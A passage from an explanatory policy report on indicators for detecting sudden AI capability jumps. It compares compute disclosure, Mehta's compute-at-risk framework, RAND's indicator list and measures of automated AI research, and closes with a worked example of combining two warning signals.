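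The filter also catches more ordinary models as chips become cheaper. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Raising the threshold would reduce notices but let more small, efficient models through. Compute alone can't solve both problems, which is a good reason to combine it with other indicators.

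### What the proposals would measure

None of the notices described above shows how a developer divides its computing between research and customers, and the same information was missing for xAI's Colossus 2. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers publish this division regularly and have an independent auditor verify it.

A developer would first log every job that runs on its chips, including the user, chip type and hours. It would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research uses 64 percent of the computing and customers use 19 percent. Other research and safeguards against misuse account for 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle.

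An early-warning office should multiply a developer's total computing by the share devoted to capabilities research. For example, if a hypothetical developer with a million H100-equivalents doubles its chips while the research share falls from 64 to 50 percent, its research computing still rises from 640,000 H100-equivalents to a million. Quarterly figures would let the office measure the delay that Whitfill and colleagues' theory leaves out.

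It would not show which capability the research is meant to improve. Sorting the research also requires judgement, because much safety research makes models more capable too. Larsen and Dean count such mixed work as capabilities research, and say they are not very confident in any single detail of the scheme.

Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, covers models that developers use internally. In its first layer, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of specialists in a field such as cybersecurity or biology, with a response planned in advance. Mehta wants this because discovering a danger doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

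The second layer borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the crisis of 2008. A bank with riskier assets must hold more capital, and a developer with riskier models would similarly have to test more and accept tighter controls. Mehta measures the possible scale of harm from a model as:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is training compute, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many systems and users it can reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme model in the industry. Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with A at 0.8 and R at 0.1. Multiplying the three gives 4 × 10²⁵. If the company then connects the model to many more of its systems and R rises to 0.5, the product rises fivefold to 2 × 10²⁶, but a compute threshold would not reflect the change because the model has had no further training.

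Two other measures adjust for uncertainty. One counts the hours that experts have spent testing the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. An hour with full access to the model's internal workings counts as much as five hours with an ordinary customer's access, though Mehta calls these access weights placeholders. The other is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta concedes that the framework's ratios and tiers could give false assurance, because nobody can audit capability as accountants audit a bank's balance sheet.

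In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer tracking a list of indicators to combining them in a formula. Their list covers reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in compute, and abilities that matter to national security. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers checked and revised.

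The list is broad enough to catch many kinds of progress, but its assessments go out of date quickly. RAND published it in April 2026, assessing frontier models as well below expert level on FrontierMath and limited in their ability to carry out complex operations on their own. That month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step simulated attack. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. RAND warns that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast.

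### What would trigger action, and what it would cost

The proposals disagree about whether an indicator should trigger an automatic response. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They expect future thresholds to be hard to define in advance and open to dispute when systems appear to reach them. They would instead treat certain events, such as a system completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, as reasons to reassess plans.

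Mehta would make part of the response automatic. Recent trends in the three measures would set the normal level of precaution, and a model that crossed an agreed danger threshold in a test would immediately face tighter controls. For the industry as a whole, he proposes a Capability Surge Index, which combines growth in compute-at-risk at the largest developers with dangerous test results and the slope of benchmark scores. If the index rose, the coordinator would have to explain publicly whether it was raising requirements, but it would be free to decide either way. Bank regulators already use the gap between a country's credit and its long-run trend in this way.

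The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to draw up thresholds for automated AI research. If AI crossed one, the government would consider moving people and chips into safety research, defence and ordinary products. The institute does not argue that current evidence justifies such a move. Larsen and Dean would go further and cap the share of computing used to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

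Automatic responses make sense when they are cheap and easy to reverse. For example, an extra week of testing does little harm if the alarm is false. Officials should weigh more than one indicator before ordering a company to move half its computing to other work, because a false alarm would then be very expensive.

The costs are only partly known. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, based on a staff of 184. Anthropic's lease from xAI costs about that much every two days. The recommended budget would let CAISI place staff at developers, which now decide whether to cooperate with its tests. The institute expects that a coordinated response to automated research would need substantially more funding.

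Mehta leaves cost estimates to a future pilot, and RAND's recommendations list possible funders but no amounts. Audited compute disclosure would require logging software, staff to classify jobs, and auditors with access to confidential records. Larsen and Dean's cap would place a far greater burden on a company. In their example, it would take almost half of the company's computing away from capabilities research, though some of that computing could serve paying customers.

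### Watching automated AI research

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of sudden capability gains. If models write the code, choose the experiments and interpret the results, a developer could improve its next model much faster with the same chips, funding and staff. The usual outside evidence would then not change before the jump. Developers can measure this automation directly, but outsiders would have to infer it from much weaker signs.

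In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. An increase this large in six months is hard to dismiss as noise, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just exceeded the trend in cybersecurity.

The figure has serious weaknesses as an indicator. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and published the result about a month before filing for its stock-market listing. Other developers don't publish a comparable number. "Leading" a task is a loose description, and the share could rise because Claude takes on many small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

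More automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest a faster trend since Mythos, while Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Something that models don't yet speed up, such as the supply of chips for experiments, may be limiting research. It is too early to call the rise in automation a false alarm, since its effects might appear only in later models.

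Forecasts from the figure are very uncertain. If the share rises by another 25 points in six months, it will be just over 50 percent in February 2027, but if it continues to rise at the same rate in log-odds, it will be above 90 percent by then. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider any plan based on slow progress once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. That would happen in February 2027 on the first projection and in about October 2026 on the second. Anthropic's measure may not match RAND's, so an official couldn't be sure of either date.

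The Institute for Progress lists measures that would be harder to misread. They include how often people have to review or correct each type of task, how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far a company's internal models surpass its public ones. The last would be especially useful because a sudden increase in the gap would mean a jump had already happened inside the company. The institute wants developers to publish these figures voluntarily. It opposes requiring this by law and thinks legal mandates should focus on risk management.

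That could fail when the figures matter most. A developer whose research accelerates has a competitive reason not to disclose it, and Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to publish unless their rivals do too. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would partly address this by requiring a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

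### How to combine two signals

An invented example shows what an office gains by combining indicators. In it, a jump follows one quarter out of ten. Signal A, a sharp rise in a developer's computing, appears before 90 percent of jumps but also in 60 percent of quiet quarters. Signal B, a strong result in a confidential test, appears before 70 percent of jumps and in 20 percent of quiet quarters.

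Assume for now that the signals are independent. In quarters before a jump, seeing A doesn't change the chance of seeing B, and the same is true in quiet quarters. An office that requires both signals then catches 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, of jumps and has a false-alarm rate of 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent. If it accepts either signal, it misses a jump only when both are absent:

hit rate = 1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 97 percent

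false-alarm rate = 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 68 percent

The table applies these rates to 1,000 quarters, of which 100 come before a jump and 900 are quiet.

| Alarm when the office sees | Jumps caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| B | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Both | 63 | 108 | 37% |
| Either | 97 | 612 | 14% |

Raising an alarm when either signal appears catches nearly every jump, but the alarms are correct only slightly more often than random guesses, which would be correct 10 percent of the time. Requiring both signals makes alarms much more reliable, but most are still false, and the office misses 37 of every 100 jumps. The better rule depends on what the office does after an alarm. An office that only makes phone calls might accept either signal, while one that can delay a release might require both.

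Indicators are rarely independent. Developers use funding to buy chips, so an investment boom can produce both a funding signal and a computing signal at many developers that are not about to make an unusual advance. Anthropic's data-centre contracts appeared in both the financial and the construction evidence, and an official who counted them as two events would be too confident.

Suppose that A and B both react to a boom, and that a quarter of quiet periods fall during one. In those periods, A appears 90 percent of the time and B 50 percent. In the other quiet periods, the rates are 50 and 10 percent. The overall false-alarm rates are still 60 and 20 percent, but the two signals now appear together in 15 percent of quiet periods instead of 12 percent. If the hit rate stays at 63 percent, the chance that a joint alarm is right falls from 37 to 32 percent. In the worst case, B would give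 a false alarm only when A did too, and the chance would fall to 26 percent, slightly lower than for B alone.

Shared causes can also make two signals miss the same jump. Neither construction data nor funding rounds revealed DeepSeek's V3. In the invented example, if B missed every jump that A missed, accepting either signal would catch 90 percent of jumps instead of 97. An office should therefore choose signals that depend on different things. Testing a model's abilities directly adds more to chip data than a second measure of spending does.

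The office can also use A to decide when to test for B. Heim and Koessler's first filter would work this way, with notice of a large training run leading to closer tests. If the office tests only after seeing A, it runs 630 tests in 1,000 quarters instead of 1,000, a saving of 37 percent. It gets 63 hits and 108 false alarms, the same as if it had tested every quarter and required both signals, but it misses seven jumps that B alone would have caught.

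A stricter first filter would save more tests but miss more jumps. The earlier notice could also improve the tests by giving evaluators time to write longer tasks. If several months of preparation raised B's hit rate from 70 to 80 percent, the two-step procedure would catch 72 jumps out of 100, compared with 70 for B alone in the original example.

The final alarm would still come only with the later signal. If A appears ten months before a release and B one month before, an office that waits for both has one month left to act. The other nine months are useful only if the office starts preparing when A appears, for example by arranging access to the model and finding people to test it.
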